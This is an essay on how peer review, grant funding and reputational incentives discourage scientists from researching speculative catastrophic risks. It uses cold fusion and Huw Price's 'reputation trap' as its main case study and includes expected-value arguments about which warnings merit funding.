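# How peer review and reputation incentives push scientists away from speculative risk research

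## How science allocates money, jobs and credit, and why catastrophic risks fit it badly

Speculative risk research studies possible catastrophes that have no precedent or have left very little data. Its subjects include engineered pathogens, extreme solar flares and advanced artificial intelligence. Some philosophers and scientists claim that established researchers avoid such subjects because working on them can damage their reputations, reduce their chances of getting publications and grants, and eventually lose them their jobs. If this is right, a warning could go unexamined for years because the people able to check it would put their careers at risk by doing so. This might lead to a false negative, in which a correct warning is dismissed.

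The claim is hard to test directly because researchers have often measured how grant panels treat ambitious biomedical projects, but seldom how anyone treats research about catastrophes. The biomedical findings do not settle the question for catastrophe research. Much depends on how scientists make a living and who judges them.

### Credit and its judges

Scientists' careers depend on credit, the recognition from peers that helps them get jobs, grants and prizes. They earn it mainly by publishing papers. In peer review, a journal's editor usually sends a submitted paper to two or three specialists, who recommend for or against publication. Funders review grant proposals in a similar way. A doctoral student builds up a record of papers under a supervisor, spends some years in temporary posts and then competes for a junior position, where a departmental hiring committee reads that record. In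 the United States, a further review, typically after about six years, decides whether the researcher gets tenure, a permanent post. For this review, the university asks outside experts in the candidate's field for letters. Nearly all the people making these judgments built their own careers by meeting the field's existing standards.

Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* cites a 2017 *Nature* editorial, which estimated that three or four in a hundred British doctoral students would end up in a permanent university post. A student who picks an unusual subject makes those poor odds worse.

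Scientists who get a post still need money for their research, and in most laboratory sciences it comes as grants for specific projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's biomedical funder, has a budget of $47.5 billion and pays out more than 80% of it this way, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). At least three assigned reviewers write critiques of each application and score it from 1 to 9, where 1 is best, as NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains. The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half, every member scores those applications, and the average becomes the final score. NIH staff then weigh the scores against the priorities of the institute that would pay, and its leadership makes the awards. Institutes used to rely on a cut-off score,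 called a funding line, beyond which they did not normally fund applications. In November 2025 NIH told them to stop relying on it and to consider the reviews as a whole.

In *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), NIH reported a record of more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round and cut the share that panels discuss to between 30 and 35%. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion, but an unusual proposal that needs an advocate in the room presumably has less chance of finding one. The number of NIH research project grants fell in fiscal 2025 and again in 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) from the AAMC, the association of American medical schools. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, receives over 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards.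 The agency estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*. Because about four in five proposals fail, applicants have good reason to spend those hours on something a panel will recognise as sound.

Since 2025, some of the people who decide on grants have not been scientists. Jennifer Troyer, who ran grant operations at NIH's genome institute until the end of that year, told NPR that awards she had signed came back because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them as unacceptable. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that the NSF's leadership has for now dropped a plan to align its grantmaking with a proposal from the same budget office. Political vetoes may well make applicants cautious too, but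 the claim about speculative risk research concerns the effect of colleagues' low opinions.

### Dangerous subjects, risky projects and novel ideas

Scientists use the word "risk" both for dangers in the world and for the chance that a project fails, and discussions of either tend to involve novelty too.

Working out how an extreme solar flare would disable satellites, and what that would do to trade and health care, is speculative risk research, even though the study may use ordinary modelling and produce an ordinary paper. A risky project is one with a high chance of failing, whatever its subject. The physicist Luis Alvarez built a 72-inch bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and later wrote that no group of peers would have approved it. If he had failed, the damage would have been an expensive instrument that did not work. Novelty is how far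 a project or paper departs from earlier work. In 2017 the palaeontologist Matthew Baron and two colleagues re-analysed dinosaur anatomy and redrew the base of a family tree that had stood for over a century. An analysis of that kind is almost certain to produce a tree, so the risk was that other scientists would not believe it.

Currie remarks that wide-ranging research is often more likely to fail, but need not be when nobody knows which approaches are good. A finding that panels mark down risky projects applies to speculative research on catastrophes only to the extent that panels think that research is likely to fail. They often will, since the applicant can promise no experiment and little data.

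Another handicap of research on catastrophes is that nobody may ever learn whether a forecast was right. If a drug does not work, researchers find out within some years. A forecast that some disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this century may be sound, but the century will almost certainly pass without the disaster. Scientists get credit when their peers can see that they were right, so a scientist who gives a sound warning may never get any. That gives scientists a reason to avoid the subject even if every referee is fair. It also gives referees a legitimate reason for doubt, because many errors can accumulate in a field where they never come to light.

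### Stanford's history of a narrowing science

Project grants and compulsory refereeing are fairly recent, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks that the biggest changes in how science is organised since the nineteenth century have narrowed what scientists can pursue. He argues this in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), a reply to the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber. Stanford had argued earlier that scientists repeatedly failed even to think of serious alternatives to the theories they held. Godfrey-Smith and Forber answered that modern scientific communities might succeed where individuals had failed, because they are larger and better connected.

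Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most people who investigated nature lived on their own wealth, patronage or another occupation. Patrons interfered, each in his own way, but few knew enough to dictate methods. Once research became a paid profession, a scientist's living depended on the judgment of colleagues who shared the same training and assumptions.

After the Second World War, governments began to pay for particular projects chosen by panels of peers. In an earlier conference abstract, *Changing Incentives and the Closing of the Scientific Mind*, Stanford called this perhaps the most important of the changes. Professors now have to persuade a panel before the work starts, where in 1900 they needed colleagues to respect the results. Stanford acknowledges that scientists quietly spend part of one grant on the next idea, but points out that this idea must itself win a grant,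 or there will be no money for the one after it.

The last change is Big Science, the move to large teams and costly shared equipment. The head of a big laboratory is responsible for the salaries of students and junior researchers, so proposing something eccentric risks their careers as well as the head's own. The juniors work on the head's programme and have little say in it. In the NIH figures Stanford cites, the median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led an NIH research grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003.

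These numbers show that young biomedical scientists gained independence later, but not that the older grant-holders proposed duller work. Longer training or an ageing workforce would have pushed the figures the same way. Much of the remaining evidence is testimony. In a survey from the 1980s, two-thirds of NSF applicants agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research. Stanford concedes that disappointed applicants would say this, so he gives more weight to administrators such as Raynard Kington, who said in 2009, as acting director of the NIH, that its system probably discouraged transformative research. Stanford also grants that it is hard to weigh this against the gains from larger and more diverse communities, and that funding more unorthodox work would mean funding more work that fails. He recommends that funders keep project grants and add prizes and long-term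 support for people.

Baldwin (2018), in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"*, found that editors and funders treated outside referees as optional through much of the twentieth century. The idea that science needs refereeing to be legitimate seems to have arisen in the United States during the Cold War. So the gatekeeping that Stanford describes tightened more gradually than a post-war turning point suggests. Early refereeing sometimes caught errors as well as obstructing good ideas. In 1936 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent *Physical Review* a paper arguing, against the prevailing view, that gravitational waves do not exist, and the editor returned it with a critical report (*In referees we trust?*, Physics Today, 2017). Physicists have since detected gravitational waves. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific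 research*, adds that some conservatism is inherent in research itself. New funding rules would not remove that part.

Stanford is concerned with theories that challenge orthodoxy. Speculative risk research often applies orthodox theory to unusual questions, so only part of his thesis carries over. Both kinds of work need approval in advance, and a panel can reject a proposal because its subject is unfamiliar, just as it can when the theory is unfamiliar.

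### Currie's cold and hot searches

Adrian Currie, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, applies Stanford's historical account to catastrophic risks. He treats research as a search through a space of possible solutions. In a cold search, researchers work methodically through the solutions closest to what is already known, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 immediately say 9 because they expect a familiar pattern, though logic doesn't require it. They are searching cold, whereas someone searching hot would give that expectation less weight and try other rules.

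Currie defines an individual's creativity as how likely they are to attempt distant solutions, and a community's creativity as how wide a range of solutions its members are likely to explore between them. Cautious researchers may together explore a wide range if they start from widely scattered positions, while bold researchers may fail to if they lose track of each other's results.

Currie argues that science as now organised rewards cautious, or "cold", searching. Some of his reasons are Stanford's, and others concern how disciplines work. The most respected journals publish work on their discipline's central questions, so work that spans two fields ends up in less respected journals and earns less credit. Gossip also contributes. Currie borrows from the philosopher Huw Price the idea of a reputation trap, a subject so disreputable that anyone who takes it seriously loses standing too.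 He also cites a formal model by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, in which cautious research can spread if successful laboratories pass on cautious strategies to new laboratories more reliably than bold strategies. Currie doesn't think any of this is bad in itself, because cold searching may be the right approach for most questions.

Currie makes an exception for existential risks, which he defines chiefly as threats to the survival of the human species or of civilisation. Typical existential risks have no precedent. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave geological traces from which researchers can reconstruct how often they happen and what they do, and humans' survival for some hundred thousand years is some evidence that natural hazards will not wipe them out in the next hundred. New technologies have no such record. The systems involved are also "wild", a term Currie shares with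 Kirsten Walsh. Their parts depend on one another so heavily that nobody can isolate one and study it, and outside shocks keep disturbing the whole. If a solar flare knocked out every satellite, for example, the damage would spread through transport, trade and politics, each altering the others. Researchers also do not know which dangers count as existential risks.

Publicity makes research on catastrophic risks harder. Human extinction attracts journalists and film-makers, so a young field will make many of its mistakes in public. Policymakers may act rashly on a weak result, or the public may stop listening after several false alarms. Scientists who raise an alarm about a technology face a more immediate danger, because even a hint of illegitimacy can drive recruits and money out of the field. The scientists best placed to notice a hazard often have grants that depend on the technology's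 good reputation.

Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given the difficulties of the subject, and he judges present science badly adapted to existential risk. His model for a better-suited science is palaeontology, where researchers with little evidence build scenarios, borrow methods from anywhere and look for partial analogies. He doesn't measure any of this, and he describes his case as informal and his list of causes as speculative and surely incomplete. Even if scientists do search conservatively ("cold"), it still has to be shown that these risks call for more exploratory ("hot") searching.

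### Schneider's objection

The philosopher of science Mike Schneider has attacked that second step, drawing on the physicist Carlo Rovelli. In *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics*, Rovelli (2018) complains that theoretical physicists have speculated too freely. They took from Thomas Kuhn the idea that science advances by sudden breaks, and from Karl Popper the idea that a theory must be open to refutation. They ended up with what Rovelli calls a "why not?" ideology, on which any idea that nobody has yet refuted deserves pursuit. The result, he says, was a great deal of useless theory. There are too many possibilities for anyone to hit on a good one by chance, and people who believe they are speculating widely are mostly recombining familiar ideas. Successful revolutions grew out of data or existing theories. Johannes Kepler used ellipses only as an approximation until the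 data forced him to accept them, and Copernicus and Einstein started from tensions inside theories that already worked.

If Rovelli is right about physics, its researchers jump around the space of possible solutions, apparently with their peers' approval, and have little to show for it. This counts somewhat against Currie's account, because research can then be highly creative in his sense and still unhealthy. The work Rovelli admires looks closer to cold searching. Currie partly concedes this when he says that his definition may not separate a creative search from a chaotic one. The example also weakens the idea that peers always favour caution, since physicists seem to have rewarded speculation of a kind their field recognised.

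Rovelli has a stake in this debate, since he helped found loop quantum gravity, a competitor of string theory. He also offers his diagnosis of physics as a belief, without measurements. Even if he is right, his advice relies on abundant data and contradictions within successful theories, and research on unprecedented catastrophes has almost no data. It does sometimes have well-tested theory to extend. Where physics or epidemiology already describes most of a danger, researchers should be able to build gradually on what is known, without speculative leaps. But his advice does not help them identify dangers that have gone unnoticed.

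The aims also differ, because a physicist wants the one true theory and wrong guesses are waste, while someone compiling a list of possible catastrophes wants to include every serious one. The list can contain many entries that come to nothing, provided that checking them takes little effort. Currie allows for this when he notes that a community may sometimes care more about exploring a field widely than about finding its most significant results.

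So Schneider's objection defeats the general claim that more leaping makes better science, but a narrower claim survives. When researchers do not know where to look, rules that penalise looking outside the usual places will lead them to miss things. Under Currie's definition of a creative community, several groups of careful people who start from very different places and answer to different judges could cover the same ground as mavericks. Funders and universities would have to allow groups with unfamiliar starting points, which they are unlikely to do for a subject that colleagues regard as faintly ridiculous.

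## The reputation trap: how a subject becomes too disreputable to study

Huw Price, from whom Currie took the idea of a reputation trap, studies how scientists come to treat a subject as ridiculous and why they then find it hard to stop. Price held a chair at Cambridge when he began publishing on the question in 2015, and he gives the fullest version of his argument in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022). His main example is cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy at around room temperature. Cold fusion is a hoped-for benefit rather than a feared catastrophe, but Price uses it because he thinks a false negative would be extremely serious for either, and because he could follow the arguments about it at first hand.

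### What happened in 1989

Atomic nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so fusion normally needs temperatures like those inside the sun. On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, in which deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen) replaces ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. They said the apparatus gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap and clean energy.

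Fleischmann and Pons went to the press early because they feared that a rival at nearby Brigham Young University would publish first, and because their own university urged them on, according to *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (Goodstein, 1994). Goodstein was a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the dispute. The short paper they published in April left out much of what another laboratory would need. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) lists the preparation of the palladium, the loading of the deuterium, the calibration and the control experiments among the things the paper omitted or left vague. Messinger, Metzler and Price are advocates, and they call their history partial in both senses of the word. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team that studies the subject with American government money.

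The evidence of a nuclear reaction was weaker than the evidence of heat. Fleischmann and Pons had reported a peak in the gamma radiation from their cell, and an MIT group replied in *Nature* that the peak was probably at the wrong energy and came from the instruments. Fleischmann called this part of the work "rubbish", according to *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, a Breakthrough Institute article that is otherwise sympathetic to him. So critics had good scientific reasons for doubt before reputation became a factor.

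On 1 May 1989, two Caltech scientists attacked the cold fusion claim at an American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore, and Goodstein thinks they put an end to it in mainstream science. One of them, the chemist Nathan Lewis, argued that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the heat measurements, that the cell might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few controls. A US Department of Energy panel reported in November in milder terms. It found no convincing evidence that a useful source of energy would result and advised against a special research programme, but it favoured modest support for well-focused experiments. Its co-chair Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize in physics, threatened to resign unless the panel stated in a preamble that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

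*Nature*'s editors were harsher about cold fusion. In March 1990 the editor, John Maddox, published a farewell to the subject, and in the same issue his colleague David Lindley wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended it sooner. Lindley's examples of confident dismissal included Ernest Rutherford's mistaken claim that practical atomic energy was moonshine.

### How the trap closes

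Price's argument concerns what scientists did after the early tests failed. When other laboratories cannot reproduce a striking claim, he argues, critics give the whole subject a name, such as "pseudoscience", that expresses contempt as well as disbelief. The contempt spreads to anyone who seems open-minded about the subject, so scientists who value their standing keep away. New results go unread, however careful they are, because the subject is disreputable. Even asking whether the dismissal was fair shows some open-mindedness, which is enough to damage the reputation of the person asking.

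Price thinks the reasoning behind this is circular. Scientists ignore new positive results because they know cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know it is pseudoscience because the early replications failed. But a failed replication is always provisional, and the new results challenge those failures. If the failures were the real reason for rejecting cold fusion, scientists should find apparent successes interesting.

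Price thinks labels such as "crank" and "crackpot" matter because they can discredit a claim without any argument. He calls them "epistemic slurs", a term he borrows from the philosopher Josh Habgood-Coote for words that express disdain towards a claim, its source or the people who believe it. A person who knows no physics can repeat them, and so can a company whose business would suffer if the claim were true.

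Price has mostly anecdotes to show that contempt spreads, though some are telling. In 2009 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Rob Duncan, a physicist and vice chancellor at the University of Missouri, to inspect a laboratory in Israel that reported excess heat. Duncan expected to find nothing, but afterwards said on television that the heat looked real. A prominent Ivy League professor then telephoned him in anger, refused to go through the data with him and called him a charlatan. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that others who had worked on the subject considered it "a career ender". When Price offered an article on the subject to an annual anthology of Australian science writing, a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

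These stories come from people who felt ill-used, yet the senior people in them suffered less than the phrase "career ender" suggests. Duncan set up a cold fusion institute at Missouri with $5.5 million of philanthropic money and later ran a laboratory at Texas Tech. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, worked on possible mechanisms for cold fusion until he died in 1994. He said *Physical Review Letters* rejected his first paper on it so contemptuously that he resigned from the American Physical Society, but he went on lecturing. Doctoral students and young lecturers have no such reputation to fall back on. If the trap works as Price says, it should stop them from ever starting this research, so there would be no anecdotes about them.

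Goodstein gives better testimony of results being ignored. In December 1993 he watched his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist, tell the physics faculty at the University of Rome that new experiments had met each of Lewis's criticisms. Scaramuzzi also reported that American and Japanese groups almost always found excess heat when the palladium held more than about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and never found it below that level. Such a threshold would have explained why the experiments worked so erratically. The professors listened politely and, by Goodstein's account, left feeling sad that so fine a scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion. Goodstein didn't blame them, and thought any mainstream audience would have reacted the same way.

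Goodstein also noted that cold fusion researchers could almost never publish in refereed journals, so their papers did not receive ordinary criticism. Because they felt besieged, they rarely criticised one another either, for fear of helping their enemies. Cranks did well in such a community. Exclusion can therefore lower the quality of a field, which makes the trap harder to judge from outside, because a visitor who finds poor work there has an honest reason to keep calling it disreputable. After some years of isolation, even an open-minded reader may be unable to separate the reputation from the evidence, though Price writes as if this were possible.

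### The evidence since then

The Department of Energy reviewed the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions again in 2004, at the request of researchers in the field. Eighteen reviewers read the researchers' survey of the evidence, and nine of them attended a one-day meeting. A third of the eighteen found the evidence at least somewhat convincing. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals. Researchers complained afterwards that they still were not getting funding.

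Price had proposed that anything with a 5% chance of being true deserved serious attention, and he emphasises that one of the eighteen reviewers in this review, slightly more than 5%, was completely convinced. But the share of reviewers who believe a claim is not the same as the probability that it is true, and the twelve unconvinced reviewers are evidence as well. The review does support the weaker point that most scientists treated the question as closed, while a panel of mainly sceptical experts who had read the material did not.

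From about 2015, Google paid for a much larger test. It spent about $10 million on around a dozen projects with some 30 researchers, and kept the programme confidential. The researchers published their results in *Nature* in 2019. They had found no sign of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons reported, but they could not rule it out because they had struggled to create the conditions under which it was supposed to appear. They also said they had learned useful things about metals loaded with hydrogen.

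Messinger and colleagues reply that the Google teams, like the laboratories of 1989, were not really replicating anything, because nobody had ever fully specified the original experiment. This is a fair criticism of the 1989 attempts. Fleischmann and Pons said at the time that only 10–20% of their electrodes gave excess heat, and one well-known negative result, from MIT, came from a single electrode. Even if the claim were true, that test would have found no excess heat 80–90% of the time. But if used too often, the same reply protects the claim against every negative result. Ramsey had already noted in his preamble that believers could discount any good experiment that found nothing by saying it had failed for unknown reasons.

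Google's involvement made the subject easier to fund. The European Union awarded nearly €4 million to one project and about €5.7 million to another, both starting in 2020. Its description of the smaller project mentions Google's interest. In the United States, ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for early-stage energy technology, held a workshop in 2021 and then gave about $10 million to eight projects. It told applicants to prioritize radiation measurements over heat measurements, because heat is easy to measure incorrectly and cannot alone show that a reaction is nuclear. The agency wanted at least one experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat on demand.

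Messinger and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that early reports from this programme were encouraging, but they still described such an experiment as something the field might achieve. They also wrote that the Japanese company Clean Planet might one day release a working reactor. In 2021 the Japanese business press had reported that Clean Planet would build a prototype in 2022 and sell a product in 2023. The city of Tokyo nevertheless awarded the company one billion yen in 2025. After 37 years, nobody has produced a demonstration of cold fusion that physicists generally accept, and that counts against it, even allowing for how little funding most of the work received.

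After his 2015 article, Price bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a device giving substantial excess heat. The inventors were Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer, and Robert Godes, who ran a company in Berkeley. In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not succeeded and that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's business dealings, but he still thought it much more likely than not that Godes had what he claimed. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided for the critics on both inventors. By Price's account, the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. In 2022 Price put the chance that Clean Planet's claims were sound at 80% or more.

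### Coyne's reply

The biologist Jerry Coyne answered Price on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). He thinks scientists rejected cold fusion on the evidence. Many laboratories rushed to test it in 1989 and failed to reproduce it. It also conflicts with theory, and nobody has detected the gamma rays that fusion ought to produce. Coyne admits that the physics is beyond his expertise and says he is following the consensus.

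Coyne's stronger argument is that scientists have an enormous incentive to look for cold fusion, because the first person to confirm it would win a Nobel Prize and supply the planet with safe energy. Price had suggested offering a prize for a reliable replication, and Coyne in effect replies that one already exists.

The reward for success probably explains why some able people have never given up on a disreputable subject. But only those who succeed get the reward, while everyone who tries risks their reputation. Someone who thinks the chance of success is 1% has to accept a 99% chance of ending up with only a damaged reputation. A tenured professor might take that bet, as Google's managers did, but a postdoctoral researcher would be unwise to.

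Coyne's point is even weaker when scientists are warning of catastrophes. An inventor who built a working cold fusion reactor would be publicly proved right, but a scientist who gives a sound warning about an improbable disaster seldom is, especially if people take precautions. The scientist therefore has little prospect of vindication to offset the reputational penalty.

Coyne's other argument is that for every ignored Galileo, vastly more people wrongly think they are Galileo. Price accepts this about the history of science in general. He cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed before winning a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The list of failures is longer. Philip Ball, a former *Nature* editor, grouped cold fusion with N-rays, a form of radiation that physicists thought they had found in 1903; polywater, a supposed new form of water from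 the 1960s; and the 1980s claim that water remembers substances once dissolved in it. Nobody keeps a full record of the claims that failed, so we cannot judge from Price's few vindicated mavericks how often mavericks are right.

Rossi's case shows how useful reputation can be. Coyne quotes the physicist and writer Ethan Siegel, who said a fair test of Rossi's device would need a reaction that sustains itself without outside power, a proper closed measurement of heat, gamma-ray detection, analysis of the materials before and after, and a team independent of Rossi. Siegel judged that the best-known test, from 2014, failed on all five counts. Rossi himself had loaded and removed the fuel. Price had written in 2015 that the testers' scientific credentials were not in doubt. People who dismissed Rossi because of his chequered past, without reading the test report, reached the right conclusion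 with much less effort.

The same shortcut misled Price's friends in another case. His interest began in 2011 with a bet against a physicist, who thought Rossi's claim less likely than a report from the OPERA experiment in Italy that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The physicist trusted OPERA because its members were respectable, but their result turned out to come from a badly connected optical cable. OPERA's reputation did not prevent the error, but it ensured that people examined the result, and the error was found within months.

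### Inductive risk and the low bar

Price could concede nearly all of this about cold fusion and keep his main argument, which is about what to do when the probability is low and the stakes are very high. He takes that argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who works on inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, weighed by the harm each error would do.

Douglas compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart attack cases, and accept many false alarms, because sending home one real case could be fatal. Courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Both are reasoning well, and their standards of proof differ because their errors have different consequences. Douglas considers whether scientists might be excused from thinking about such consequences, and concludes that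 they should have to consider them like everybody else.

Price turned this into a slogan, "high stakes/low bar". In a later essay, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he applied a reworded version to the public debate about AI. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He compares the critics of cold fusion to a ship's officers who say there is no compelling reason to expect icebergs, when they need a compelling reason to think there are none. On this view, the Department of Energy's 1989 panel, which found no convincing evidence for cold fusion, should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it.

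The comparison leaves out the cost of looking. A captain can post a lookout for very little, while a research programme uses up money and people. The rule becomes more exact if it includes these costs. Let p be the probability that a warning is correct, L the loss if the disaster happens, r the share of that loss that a study would avert, and C the cost of the study. Then the study is worth its cost if

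p × r × L > C.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a $10 million study would avert 1% of the loss. If the warning is correct, the study saves $10 billion, a thousand times its cost, so it pays for itself if the warning has more than a 0.1% chance of being correct. A scientist could be 99% sure that the warning was wrong and still have good reason to fund the study. Price's 5% bar is fifty times the 0.1% threshold, and he considered it generous to his opponents.

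The result depends heavily on r, which Price's slogan leaves out. If the study would avert only 0.01% of the loss, because nobody could do much about the disaster even with warning, p has to exceed 10%. For some warnings about unprecedented disasters, r could easily be that small, though it is harder to estimate for any particular one.

### When a hundred warnings compete

A problem arises when many warnings pass the test at once. If a hundred warnings each have the same stakes and costs as in the example and a 0.2% chance of being correct, every study is worth $20 million on average and costs $10 million, so all of them pass. Together they cost $1 billion. A funder with $100 million can pay for only ten, and the rule provides no way to choose which ten. If the warnings are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred is correct is about 18%, but the chance that at least one of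 the ten funded studies deals with a correct warning is about 2%.

The funder could also spend the money elsewhere. Suppose $10 million spent on a well-understood hazard would avert $100 million of expected loss. A speculative warning would then have to do at least as well, so p must exceed 1%, ten times the original threshold. In general, the funder should rank everything it might pay for by p × r × L ÷ C and fund from the top. This ranking still takes a warning's high stakes into account, but passing the simple test isn't enough to justify funding it.

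The best argument for relying on reputation is that it filters out wrong warnings at almost no cost. Suppose there are a thousand disreputable warnings with the same stakes, and two are correct. Studying all of them would cost $10 billion and avert $20 billion of loss, a net gain of $10 billion. If scientists' contempt eliminated 95% of the wrong warnings and, unfairly, one of the two correct ones, studying the remaining 51 or so would cost roughly $500 million and avert $10 billion of loss. Even this crude and unfair filter would preserve a net gain of about $9.5 billion for a twentieth of the money.

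This works only because, in the example, the filter removes a much larger share of wrong warnings than of correct ones. If contempt eliminated 95% of both, funders would be paying to study a random sample, and each dollar would achieve no more than it would without a filter. So Price and his critics mainly disagree about how well disrepute tracks error. It probably does so fairly well when scientists first form an opinion, since they know their subject and have usually seen something wrong. The reputation trap is supposed to arise later, when the opinion has become fixed and nobody checks it against new work. Price agrees that ordinary science needs reputation for quality control, but he asks for exceptions where dismissing a correct claim would be especially harmful.

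Warnings of catastrophe pose a further difficulty because the people who issue them can choose L, the size of the loss. Anyone can say that a danger threatens civilisation, and the larger the claimed loss, the smaller the probability p needed to pass. If the loss in the example is $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the bar falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and nobody can tell a probability that small from zero by judgment.

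### The trouble with estimating p

Even specialists with good theory find very small probabilities hard to estimate. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, some people asked whether its collisions could start a reaction that would destroy the Earth. A team of physicists calculated a reassuring upper limit on the risk. They later revised their paper, and according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the limit changed by a factor of ten, to no more than one in 50,000 on the most conservative assumptions. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argued that the revision was adequate as science, but that the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the flawed first version. As far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven sought a new authorisation.

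One in 50,000 was an upper limit, and the physicists did not think the risk was that high. But if respected specialists can change a limit tenfold on a question in their own field, nobody should put much trust in an estimate of the probability that a warning from the fringe is correct.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) deals with how to handle this. Its authors want risk assessors to ask how reliable their own argument is, including the theory and the calculation behind it, as well as what the argument concludes. The idea can be put in a formula. The probability of a disaster equals

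(probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of this kind contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the argument's figure.

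This supports Price up to a point. A scientist who says that the chance of cold fusion, or of some unlikely catastrophe, is practically zero has usually forgotten to include the chance of being mistaken. But this correction slightly raises the probability of every claim that experts have dismissed, so it can't help anyone choose among warnings. Choosing also introduces a bias, because the warnings that pass any given threshold will include many whose probability somebody has overestimated, and enthusiasts do most of the estimating. Price, for example, had followed the field for years and met its leading people, but was still too optimistic about the inventors he bet on.

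It is sensible to spend a little before spending a lot. If an outside expert could review a warning for $20,000, reviewing all hundred would cost $2 million, a fifth of the price of one full study, and the reviews could raise some probabilities and lower others. ARPA-E planned something similar for cold fusion. It would fund one convincing experiment first and offer wider support only if that succeeded. A reputation trap does most harm at this stage, because a careful reading of a disreputable paper costs the funder little but the reviewer may lose standing for it, as Duncan did.

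### Evidence that controversy changes what scientists study

Price's account predicts that scientists will leave a subject, or never enter it, to avoid trouble. Such people are hard to find, and cold fusion offers few examples beyond researchers' accounts of themselves. The sociologist Joanna Kempner was able to question scientists whose work had drawn political criticism. In the early 2000s, critics in American politics publicly attacked a list of their NIH grants, many for research on sexual behaviour and drug use, as a waste of taxpayers' money. The NIH defended all the grants, and no one on the list lost funding.

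Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the scientists who held the listed grants and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter said they had dropped whole topics from their research. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise the work.

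These scientists had kept their funding and their agency's support, yet a quarter of them still gave up topics. That is direct evidence that controversy alone can change what people study. However, Kempner relied on scientists' own accounts, those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and she had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. The attacks also came from outside science. A scientist attacked by politicians may gain sympathy from colleagues, while one in a reputation trap has lost their respect. Contempt from peers seems likely to deter people at least as much, because peers decide on jobs and grants, but Kempner's survey did not test that.

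For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner and two colleagues asked 41 researchers at leading American departments what kept them from pursuing or publishing work. The researchers said that formal rules affected them, but that informal limits, including how they expected colleagues and the public to react, affected them more. The sample was small, and the interviews cannot show how much research went undone.

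Cold fusion researchers have changed their vocabulary, as half of Kempner's respondents did. Since the early 2000s many have called their subject "condensed matter nuclear science" or "low-energy nuclear reactions". In 2020 a NASA group reported fusion inside a room-temperature metal, and one of its physicists insisted to a reporter that this was not cold fusion. Price thinks the group was protecting itself from the trap. The physicists also had a technical reason for the distinction, since they set off the reaction with energetic radiation and believed that the fusing nuclei were locally very hot. Changing a subject's name helps people get work done, but it also makes it harder for later readers to connect new results with old ones.

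### Lending reputation to disreputable risks

If contempt for a subject can spread, respect might too. Google's name helped the European Union and ARPA-E justify spending on cold fusion, and when the Japanese boiler manufacturer Miura announced its partnership with Clean Planet, its press release mentioned the interest of a large American technology company. By then, Price had helped set up an institution meant to make research on neglected catastrophic risks more respectable.

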